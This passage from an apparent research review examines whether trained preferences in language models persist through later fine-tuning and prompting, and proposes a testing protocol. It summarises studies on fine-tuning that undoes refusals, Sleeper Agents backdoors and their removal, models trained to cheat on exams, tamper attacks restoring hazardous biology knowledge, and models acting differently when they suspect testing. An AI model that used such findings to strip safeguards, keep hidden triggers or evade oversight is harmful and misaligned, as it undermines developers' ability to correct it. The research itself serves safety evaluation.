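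It can also be hard to predict which prompts will trigger a behaviour. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt during training that makes bad behaviour seem expected, hoping the model won't generalise it. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on bad data without inoculation identified as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a particular answer format. With inoculation, it almost never did so when there was no system prompt, but did so close to 100% of the time when the inoculation prompt was present. In some training runs, a prompt with the opposite meaning, which told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back. A second inoculation prompt gave much cleaner results, so predictability varies between inoculation prompts.

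Models depended less on cues when they trained on answers they had written themselves. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, the training-time prompt triggered misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's. Utility control uses another model's simulated votes, which might tie its effects more closely to the question format. But this comparison may not carry over, because a single-letter answer is natural for any model to write.

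Nobody knows what the equivalent of a Python string would be for preferences that came from pretraining. News articles, forum posts and fiction are reasonable guesses, since they resemble the text the model first learned those preferences from.

### Drift over long conversations

A prompt's effect can also fade without any opposing instruction. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured the personality traits of prompted characters as conversations went on. The traits shifted from those of the assigned character toward those of the same model with no persona, especially when the user was pursuing a task. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed cause is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes.

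If utility control changes the default preferences in a model's weights, this type of drift should cause those preferences to re-emerge over a long conversation as the effect of a user's persona prompt fades.

The default can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how assistant-like a model's activations were over conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations stayed in the normal range during coding and writing, but moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever mode training reinforced most. After utility control, that mode might be the installed character or an older one.

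Personas may be less stable in long coding sessions. In *ContextEcho* (2026), 17 of 23 models crossed a threshold for persona drift in such sessions. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, did not reliably reset the drift, and the average change across 169 compactions was only −0.03. But the models were continuing a transcript that another model had written, so some may have been imitating its style. The benchmark did not test drift in sessions that the models had produced themselves.

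These studies measured personality, tone and internal activations, not choices between outcomes. The closest evidence on utilities is Mazeika and colleagues' software-log test, which found little drift. But a log is passive text and may affect a model much less than a long emotional conversation in which the model's own earlier replies are part of the prompt.

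## Comparison with safety training and planted behaviours

Few researchers have tested whether a trained preference lasts, but there is much more evidence about refusals and planted behaviours. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers train bad habits into "model organisms", which are models made for studying such behaviour. Training on a handful of contrary examples undoes refusals, but ordinary training weakens them less than is commonly thought. Planted behaviours have survived attempts to remove them in some models, but in others they mostly disappeared after training on 500 unrelated examples.

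### Refusals after further training

The best-known demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken safety training is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned two safety-trained assistants, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and gave each 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training on ten harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama.

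Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, but still a lot. One pass through Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. The researchers suggest that the models forgot some of their safety training, or that training to be helpful conflicted with it. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

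Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, also tested the raw pretrained models. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. These baselines make it possible to calculate how much of the safety training's effect remained after later training. The table shows how often each assistant gave a harmful answer.

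| Later training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Retention | Gemma-1.1-7B | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% |
| School arithmetic | 3.3% | 97% | 2.9% | 99% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 79% | 2.8% | 99% |
| Summaries of chats | 23.4% | 67% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | −30% | 81.6% | 5% |

By this measure, ordinary fine-tuning left at least two-thirds of the safety training in place in Llama and nearly all of it in Gemma. Retention of 67% might be tolerable for a preference about kayaks, but it is a bad result for safety, because a model that answers 23% of harmful requests is a serious problem. The raw models are an imperfect baseline, because text predictors often ramble instead of answering. A better baseline would probably have a higher rate of harmful answers, which would raise the retention figures.

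However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on the same arithmetic problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. Differences in training settings may partly explain the conflicting results, since higher learning rates and smaller batches generally worsened the damage in the 2023 experiments.

### The first few words of an answer

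Why would so few harmful examples be enough? Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) × P(rest of the answer | harmful first token)

Suppose both factors are 0.9, so that the model gives the harmful answer 81% of the time. Safety training can cut this rate below 0.1% by lowering the first factor to 0.001 and leaving the second unchanged. The model then looks safe, but anything that restores the first factor brings back the whole harmful answer.

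Two of their measurements support this account. When they made the raw Llama model begin its answers with a short apology, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without safety training. When they began the safety-trained model's answer with five tokens of a harmful one, it continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

They also tried protecting the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by a weight:

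w_t = 2σ( β_t [ log π_aligned(y_t) − log π(y_t) ] )

Here π is the current model's probability for the token, π_aligned is the original safety-trained model's, σ is the logistic function and β_t sets how strongly the loss limits change at position t. The weight is 1 when training begins. If training has made a token ten times as likely as it was, the weight at the second to fifth positions, where β_t is 2, is 0.02 and learning has almost stopped. From the sixth position on, where β_t is 0.1, the weight is 0.89 and training continues nearly as usual.

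With this protection, 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The chat summaries raised the rate to 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well as it did without the protection. This is good evidence that most of the effect comes from the opening tokens.

Safety training can be made deeper, however. The researchers retrained Llama on data that included 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it only 2.8% of the time, although harmful fine-tuning could still undo its safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged training method suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

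### Training methods and mixed-in safety data

The objective used in later training may also affect how much safety survives. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless tasks with six training objectives, then tested them with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. They conclude that the objective hardly matters for safety in runs of 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, but that SFT and DPO leave models more vulnerable than the other objectives do in runs of 200,000 tokens or more.

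Their averages support this only in part. On arithmetic, jailbreaks succeeded 8.5% of the time after SFT, less often than after four of the other five objectives. The highest rate, 11.5%, came from a method that the researchers count among the safer ones, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. On the other three datasets, every average fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the margins of error overlapped. Averaging over short and long runs could hide a difference that appears only in the long ones. DPO and the objective with the lowest rate on arithmetic also used unsafe answers as examples to avoid, while SFT did not, so the comparison is uneven.

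The study's personality tests come closer to measuring preferences. After the longest runs with SFT and DPO, the model agreed more with statements typical of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, but it showed no significant change with the penalty method. So harmless task data can apparently shift measured traits, and constraining the training can limit the shift.

A clearer case of safety training that lasted comes from Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. The test has 144 simulated tasks in which a model uses tools, such as freeing space on a full disk, where a careful agent would check which files matter. Four open models scored poorly on safety at first. Plaut trained them with DPO for safety and then with DPO for helpfulness, and measured persistence as

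Persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

For example, if scores were 2.26 after both kinds of training, 1.0 after helpfulness training only and 2.5 after safety training only, persistence would be (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0) = 84%, the average Plaut found. The helpfulness-only score serves as a matched control, which many other studies lack.

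The DPO result of Chen and colleagues suggests why so much survived. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated across the training data, so the more helpful answer was about as likely to be the safer one as the less helpful answer was. DPO on such data should leave the model's safety roughly unchanged. In a chat about a harmful request, by contrast, the answer that does what the user asked is also the unsafe one. The models in this study had only just learned their safe behaviour, as Llama had only just learned the citizen assembly's preferences, so they are a better comparison for utility control than a commercial assistant's refusals.

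Whoever does the later training can also mix in examples that support the earlier behaviour. In the 2023 experiments, adding 500 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, so more examples did not help. The choice of examples may matter more than the number. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, compares four ways to stop narrow fine-tuning from causing broad misbehaviour. The best was to mix in general examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them.

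### Filtering pretraining data

The most durable safeguard in this literature keeps knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Earlier safeguards added in post-training generally failed within a few hundred steps.

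The contrast was sharper when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to the removed subject. The filtered models' scores on that subject stayed flat, while a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the subject quickly stopped working.

Developers may not be able to make preferences last by shaping them through pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and these did not consistently resist later fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, and not for propensities such as toxicity or following a set of principles. Fitted utilities describe propensities. A model's preference for horses over kayaks does not come from a small set of documents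 that a developer could remove, as knowledge of a laboratory technique does.

### Planted behaviours

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain cue. They then used SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training to try to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. The planted behaviour survived, and many readers took this as a sign that later training might fail to remove an unwanted goal.

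A 2026 replication with two Llama models produced much less uniform results. The researchers varied model size, the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) and how they prepared the training answers. In the "distilled" versions, a model reasoned in writing before giving the training answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. They tried to remove the planted behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers, or on helpful answers in pirate speech, a style unrelated to that behaviour.

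| Model and installation | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP optimiser | Still present | Gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

In the original experiments, larger models and distilled versions kept the behaviour longer. Here, the smaller model kept it better, and distillation made it easier to remove. The version that kept the behaviour best also had the least training, with 37 million tokens of answers compared with 127 to 181 million for the others.

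The pirate training may not have removed the planted behaviour, since it came back when the researchers trained the 70B models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in ordinary training and returned as the same training continued, so testing in between would have shown a complete loss.

A second set of experiments planted 15 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviours installed by training all the weights lasted longer than those installed with LoRA. They were least durable when later training kept adjusting the same LoRA weights, as de la Fuente and Conmy had also found. Even when all the weights had been trained, later training on pirate answers reduced the planted behaviours by about a quarter on average before the models' maths scores had fallen by 10%. Model size had no clear effect. In Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones did slightly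 better at one learning rate and no better at another.

The same experiments are also relevant to the second loss in utility control, which protects the model's ordinary behaviour. Planted behaviours were easier to remove when their training also included many examples of the model behaving normally. The researchers' best guess is that these examples kept the normal behaviour easy to return to. If so, the second loss might make the assembly's preferences easier to lose. De la Fuente and Conmy's tentative result with replay suggests the opposite, so the question remains open.

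Some planted behaviours were easily lost in later training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with LoRA on 43,000 examples to follow disguised instructions. It followed them in 82% of tests at first, but in only 8% after training on 500 examples from Alpaca. Flattery, which other researchers had taught through documents, fell from 22 of 25 answers to almost none. In a small informal test, a false belief about a celebrity fell only from 77% to 29%, perhaps because it changed something the model already knew about instead of adding something new. A trained preference also changes something that already exists, but the belief was in a different model, so the comparison is weak.

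*Narrow finetuning is different* suggests that narrow fine-tuning may generally be more fragile than conventional training. Most of these results fit that idea, though recent learning is not always fragile. When researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to an exam and then on pirate speech, the model forgot few of the answers.

### Removed behaviours that come back

Developers also want the removal of an unwanted behaviour to last. Removal is arguably closer to utility control than planting a behaviour is, because in both removal and utility control the old behaviour might return. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on exam questions by copying a wrong answer hinted at in the prompt. This raised its cheating rate from 26.1% to 70.3%. They used several methods to remove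 the cheating, then trained the resulting models again on either unrelated reasoning problems or the original cheating examples.

| Removal method | Right after removal | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL, the researchers' method, is a version of GRPO. It stores answers in which the model misbehaved, cuts them off at random points and rewards the model for recovering from there. It builds on the idea behind the safety examples that begin badly and end in a refusal.

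For SFT, the cheating rate almost doubled after unrelated training, but retention was still 92% because the removal had lowered the rate so much. The rates were measured on only about 110 questions, so the increase is roughly five more cheated answers, though it is an average over three runs. After training on 2,000 cheating examples, retention was 54% for SFT and 71% for PEARL.

It is hard to tell why the cheating rate rose slightly under unrelated training. The original model cheated 26.1% of the time, and the model trained to cheat did so 70.3% of the time. Both rates are higher than the rate just after removal, so the rise could be a return towards either one, or simple drift.

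Results from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, are more informative. After the same reasoning examples, the cheating rate went from 3.9% to 4.5% for SFT and from 1.6% to 4.0% for PEARL. GRPO had failed on this model, leaving it cheating 74.8% of the time, and the reasoning examples reduced that to 5.2%. The three models started at very different rates but ended within about a point of one another, well below the original Qwen model's 19.8%. This convergence fits dilution better than elasticity. However, the GRPO model had also lost much of its ability to answer questions at all, so part of its improvement came from regaining that ability.

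In a second experiment, He and colleagues used SFT, GRPO and PEARL to remove the broad misbehaviour that follows from training on insecure code. SFT and GRPO gave similar misbehaviour rates at first, 3.8% and 3.2%, but after training on 18,000 more insecure-code examples the rates were 14.8% and 6.3%. The rate with PEARL stayed below 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning data had hardly any effect.

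Retraining on the original bad data is a severe test whose results are easy to misread. Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of whether a model has lost knowledge add substantial new information to it. Similarly, 2,000 cheating examples could teach a model to cheat even if no trace of the old habit remained. Checking for this would require training a model that never had the habit on the same examples and comparing the two.

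### How far the comparison with preferences goes

Like the planted behaviours, utility control was added late in training using narrow data, but it used far less data. The behaviours in the *Sleeper Agents* replication took tens of millions of tokens to install, and later training on pirate speech still removed some of them. On this comparison, the assembly's preferences look fragile.

A safety-trained model, however, can still write the harmful answers it refuses to give. Later training only has to stop the refusal, and the same change works for nearly every harmful request, which is probably why ten examples can be enough. Undoing an assembly's ranking of 373 outcomes is more complicated, because some outcomes have to move up and others down. To bring back the whole old ranking, something would have to restore the preferences together, such as a change of persona. This is plausible, because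 a few dozen examples about other questions had a similar effect on some of Liu and colleagues' opinion models. But those opinions all followed one party line, and the differences between Llama's old ranking and the assembly's may not follow any such common pattern.

Ordinary training data also discourages refusal more than it discourages most preferences, because nearly every example shows a model doing what the user asked. Arithmetic problems and chat summaries neither favour nor oppose a preference for the kayak, so the loss of refusal under harmless training probably overstates how much a typical preference would weaken. Preferences that compete with helpfulness are an exception, as the results on compassion for animals suggest. Even preferences that the data does not oppose can fade, as many planted behaviours did under unrelated training.

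The idea of shallow training is hard to apply to utility control because the trained answers are single letters. All the training falls on the first token, which is the part of an answer that later fine-tuning changed most in the refusal experiments. A developer could protect that token during later training, but this would preserve the letter choices and not necessarily the preferences the model expresses in an essay.

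Most planted behaviours are protected from later training because they depend on a cue that it almost never includes. A default preference lacks this protection because it operates in ordinary conversations, which later training does include. But questions about outcomes that are answered with a letter are probably almost as rare in ordinary data as an artificial cue, so the installed preferences might survive on those questions after fading everywhere else.

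A few contrary examples could probably undo much of an installed preference, and the score just after training would probably be a poor guide to how long it lasts. But these experiments cannot supply a rate of loss for fitted utilities, because retention of even a single behaviour varies too much between models. Training on the same chat summaries removed a third of Llama-2's safety training but almost none of Gemma's, and pirate speech suppressed the same planted behaviour in every 70B model but not in one of the 8B models.

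## Tests that a claim of utility control should pass

Mazeika and colleagues measured their retrained Llama just after training. A developer who wants to rely on its new preferences also needs to know how much of them remains after other people train and prompt the model. Nobody appears to have published a protocol for testing this. Research on safety training and planted behaviours provides some parts of such a protocol, and the experiments on opinions, values and personas suggest the rest.

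*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?* concludes that developers still have to re-check a behaviour after later training.

### Six kinds of disturbance

| Disturbance | What to run | Origin of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated SFT | Ordinary instructions, with one set of answers from the original model and another from an unrelated model | Published for planted behaviours; the second set of answers is an inference |
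| Later DPO and RL | Answer pairs that have no bearing on the outcomes; rewards for mathematics and code | Inference |
| Opposing training | Examples of the old choices, in rising numbers and rising shares | Published for opinions by Liu and colleagues |
| System prompts and personas | The same prompts for the trained and the original model | Inference from the persona experiments |
| Cues from earlier training | The same choices inside news articles, forum posts and fiction | Published for misbehaviour; the choice of cues is a guess |
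| Choices with consequences | Tasks that the model must carry out after choosing them | Published for tasks, but not after utility control |

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* could not rule out that a preference faded because the fine-tuned model imitated the original model. A researcher can check this by running the later training on two sets of answers, one written by the original model and the other by an unrelated model. If the preference fades only with the original model's answers, imitation is the most likely cause.

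A developer should test utility control against later RL as well as later SFT, because a result from one training method can't stand in for the others. De la Fuente and Conmy tested only SFT, and they name RL aimed at capabilities as an important next question. The opinion experiments suggest that DPO and GRPO on neutral data do less damage than SFT, but the GRPO results conflict across the animal compassion studies. After testing each method separately, the developer should also run them in sequence, because real post-training combines them that way.

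Tests should include choices with consequences because later training can change what a model does while leaving its stated values almost intact. In the simplest design, the model picks one of two tasks and then has to do it. For outcomes that are not tasks, such as a new carbon tax, the model could make the choice as part of a job, such as dividing a research budget between two policies.

A developer should test the model on all the prompts, cues and tasks right after utility control, and again after later training, to avoid mistaking gaps in the original training for fading.

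### Refitting the utilities

An agreement score does not show what a model's preferences have changed to, so the researcher should fit the model's utilities again after each disturbance. Each fit should use the same pairs of outcomes, because the usual adaptive selection would give each version of the model different pairs. With an open-weight model, the researcher can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly, in both option orders, instead of sampling ten answers.

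A linear regression then compares the new utilities with the target's and with the model's prior ones:

u_later = a + b · u_target + c · u_prior + e

Here u_later is the list of refitted utilities, u_target is the list fitted to the assembly's votes, and u_prior is the original model's list. The researcher first puts all three lists on the same scale, for example by giving each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then chooses a, b and c to make the errors e as small as possible.

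| What happened | Weight on target (b) | Weight on prior (c) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed preferences held | High | Low | Small |
| The model went partway back | Medium | Medium | Small |
| The model reverted | Low | High | Small |
| The model drifted elsewhere | Low | Low | Large |

Because utility control does not match its target perfectly, later regression results should be compared with those from the same regression run just after the training, not with ideal values of 1 and 0.

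The two lists overlap, because the original Llama already agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of the test questions. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed, that much agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67, which makes the standard errors of b and c about a third larger than for uncorrelated lists. The true correlation is probably higher, because the six-voter labels are noisy. A few hundred outcomes should still be enough, but if the target were much closer to the prior, it would be hard to distinguish reversion from retention with the regression.

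Rescaling can hide a loss of preference strength, because a model could keep its ranking while becoming nearly indifferent between the outcomes. The researcher should therefore report the spread of the utilities before rescaling. Reporting how well the fit predicts held-out choices is also useful, since a poor result would mean that one ranking no longer describes the model.

The test should include outcomes that were not used in utility control. Mazeika and colleagues held out questions but not outcomes. Setting aside 75 of their 373 outcomes would give 2,775 pairs of unseen outcomes for testing, slightly more than their current 2,550 test questions, and still leave over 44,000 pairs for training.

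Liu and colleagues similarly kept half their survey questions out of training. The models' lean on those questions followed the split in the training data only between about 30–70 and 70–30, and levelled off beyond that range. More one-sided training made the preference look stronger on the trained questions but added little on the held-out ones.

### The matched control

Suppose a company fine-tunes the retrained Llama on its support tickets, and the model's agreement with the assembly falls from 90.6% to 82.0%. Agreement was 73.2% before utility control, which added 17.4 points. Of those, 8.8 remain, so simple retention is 51%.

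The company then trains the original Llama, which never went through utility control, on the same tickets with the same settings. Its agreement rises from 73.2% to 76.0%. The tickets may have shifted its preferences slightly, or just made it better at answering in the required format. Either way, a model without utility control scores 76.0% after this training, so only the remaining 6.0 points can be attributed to utility control.

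Controlled retention = (trained model − original model, both after later training) / (trained model − original model, both before it)

= (82.0 − 76.0) / (90.6 − 73.2) = 6.0 / 17.4 = 34%

Without the control, the company would have overstated what was left by half.

The subtraction assumes that the tickets would have added the same 2.8 points to both models. This may be wrong because the retrained model had less room to improve. Other reasonable formulas give different answers. Plaut's persistence measure for safety training uses the control's later score in the denominator too, which gives 6.0/14.6, or 41%. The log-odds of agreement, which stretch the scale near 100%, give 29%. Developers should publish all four scores so that readers can apply other formulas.

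The same control works for utilities. Before and after the later training, the researcher subtracts the original model's utility for each outcome from the retrained model's, then checks how much of the first difference remains in the second.

### How certain the figure would be

If the 2,550 test questions were independent, the 6.0-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. If we also allow for error in the 17.4 points, the 95% interval for controlled retention would run from about 21% to 48%. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow that interval a little.

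But the questions are not independent, because they draw on only 373 outcomes. Each outcome appears in about 14 test questions, and each question shares an outcome with about 25 others. If the support tickets lower the utility of "You receive a kayak", the model may change several of its answers about the kayak at once. If results on questions with a shared outcome correlate at 0.05, the standard error grows by about half and the interval widens to roughly 14% to 55%. A researcher can estimate the actual standard error by repeatedly resampling outcomes, each with all its questions, instead of single questions.

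Variation between training runs could matter even more. In the opinion experiments, the standard deviation across random seeds ranged from 1 to 8 points. If it were 4 points for both Llamas, the gap between one retrained model and one control would have a standard error of 5.7 points from this source alone. Three pairs of runs would reduce that to 3.3 points, which would still leave some doubt about a 6.0-point gap. A test should therefore use at least three seeds, and they should cover both the utility control and the later training.

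Measurement conditions can also create false differences. De la Fuente and Conmy report that an 8.3-point gap in harmful actions shrank to 0.2 points when they measured the models together. They now evaluate competing models in one session where possible, and otherwise include the base model in each batch as a check. An earlier grader also flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and the error varied by model.

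Tests should count unusable answers separately. One model that de la Fuente and Conmy trained only on the philosophy gave a final answer to about 71% of the hard science questions, compared with 98% for the base model. It tended to leave the harder ones unfinished, so a score based only on finished answers would have overstated its accuracy. Fitted utilities have the same problem when a model stops answering "A" or "B" after later training.

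### Following the whole decline

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, built a tool that tracks a model throughout fine-tuning. The attacker in their tests trains an open-weight model on biology texts to restore dangerous knowledge that its developer had removed. The tool tests the model at the start and then every 100 steps, up to 500. Its score at step t is

Score(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

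where safety is the error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The overall result is the area under this curve, which the paper calls the tamper resistance integral. A model that holds out for 400 steps therefore beats one that fails at step 50, even if they end up in the same place.

Multiplying the safety score by capability stops a broken model from scoring high overall. One Llama with a built-in defence averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability, and it came last of the eleven models tested. The curves also showed temporary recoveries, which could look like lasting resistance if models were tested only at a single endpoint. The ranking is less reliable because each benchmark had only 100 questions and several models scored within a few thousandths of one another.

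Dahlgren and Muhamed designed the tool so that users can supply their own benchmarks and training data. Measuring preferences would take several further changes:

- Outcome comparisons in both orders would replace the biology questions, with far more than 100 of them.
- Unrelated and opposing data would replace the biology texts. The tool would also need DPO and RL, because its attacks use only ordinary next-token training.
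- Every run would include the original model, and controlled retention would replace the safety score, because raw agreement is already high in an unmodified Llama.
- Tests would be more frequent at the start, and the training would last longer. The current 500 steps cover only 4,000 examples, while some of the opinion changes that Bhatia and colleagues measured were nearly complete after a tenth of the training.

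Researchers should plot capability as its own curve instead of multiplying the preference score by it, so that readers can see which of the two fell. Capability is also weak evidence about preferences. Liu and colleagues found that general task performance did not change systematically with the mix of opinions in the training data.

Reporting how many later examples it takes for controlled retention to drop below 50% and stay there would make the curves easier to compare. Retention can recover temporarily, so the first drop below 50% may not last.

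The other measure is the amount of opposing data needed to reverse the preference. The preference can be counted as reversed when the model returns to its old answer on most of the questions where the old and new preferences differ. Testing should start with small amounts, since ten harmful examples undid refusals in one model and a 2% share of conflicting examples was enough to override the Charter documents. Liu and colleagues raised the opposing share in steps of 10 percentage points, which would be too coarse to find an effect at 2%.

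A reversal dose can also distinguish models that look identical at release. Among Liu's three-stage models that ended up politically neutral, 40 opposing examples flipped an average of 84% of answers in models that started out Republican and 26% in models that started out Democratic. A developer who uses utility control to remove a political slant would want to know how easily the resulting neutral model's answers can be flipped.

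### Three grades of claim

Almost any preference survives some training and disappears after enough of it, so a pass-or-fail verdict would be misleading. Developers could instead make one of three claims, each with its own evidence. This grading is an inference from the experiments, not an existing standard.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Holds at release | Unseen outcomes, several question formats, ordinary system prompts and personas, choices with consequences, at least three seeds |
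| Holds under routine fine-tuning | All of the above, plus controlled retention after unrelated SFT, DPO and RL, with the number of examples |
| Holds under opposition | All of the above, plus adversarial prompts, cues from earlier training and the dose of opposing data that reverses the preference |

Developers should state the limits of each claim. For example, a developer might report that controlled retention stayed above 60% in all three runs after 10,000 unrelated SFT examples. A customer who plans to train on 100,000 examples would then know that the claim does not cover that much training. The developer should choose the 60% threshold before seeing the results.

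Models that suspect they are being tested may choose differently than they would in deployment, which makes all these results harder to extend to ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### Can any preference survive unlimited retraining?

The third claim may be empty for open-weight models, since anyone can download one and train it until the preference is gone. Evidence from safety training supports this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine ways of removing their safeguards. For each combination of model and attack, they searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10%. Every model, including five with special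 defences against this kind of training, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack.

An attacker with enough data could repeat utility control with a different target, so developers cannot honestly claim unlimited resistance. They can still report how much opposing data the model withstood. This is useful because most customers who fine-tune a model are not attacking it, and they are less likely to reverse the change by accident if reversing it takes more data.

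The protocol should adopt three practices from Hossain and colleagues. They separate accidental damage from deliberate attacks, which corresponds to the difference between the second and third claims. They search over training settings, because a single badly chosen learning rate can make a fragile model look robust. They also cap the loss of capability, which excludes runs that change a model's answers only by breaking the model.

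Someone other than the developer should run the opposing tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When outside teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

### Keeping preferences open to correction

The opposite worry is that utility control might make preferences too hard to change. If nothing could change them, a mistake in the target would be permanent. The simulated assembly could easily be wrong, and even a perfect assembly would go out of date as public opinion changed.

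A preference can be both durable and correctable, because accidental changes and deliberate corrections usually involve very different data. A sensible aim is a preference that persists through unrelated training and a few stray contradictions but changes after a second round of utility control about as large as the first, which used roughly 10,000 questions. The protocol should therefore include a correction test, in which the developer picks a new target, such as a second assembly with different members, repeats the original procedure and reports how many examples it takes to reach the same level of agreement.

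Based on the opinion experiments, SFT would probably pass this test, but DPO combined with GRPO might not, even if its results looked durable.

Resisting deliberate attacks still conflicts with allowing corrections. Nothing in the weights separates an authorised correction from an attack that uses the same data, so a method that makes 10,000 opposing examples useless to an attacker also makes them useless to the developer. The developer can keep the weights from before utility control and start again from those, but a customer who has only the released model can't, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. For an open-weight model, a very high reversal dose should therefore count as a strength only if the model also passes the correction test.
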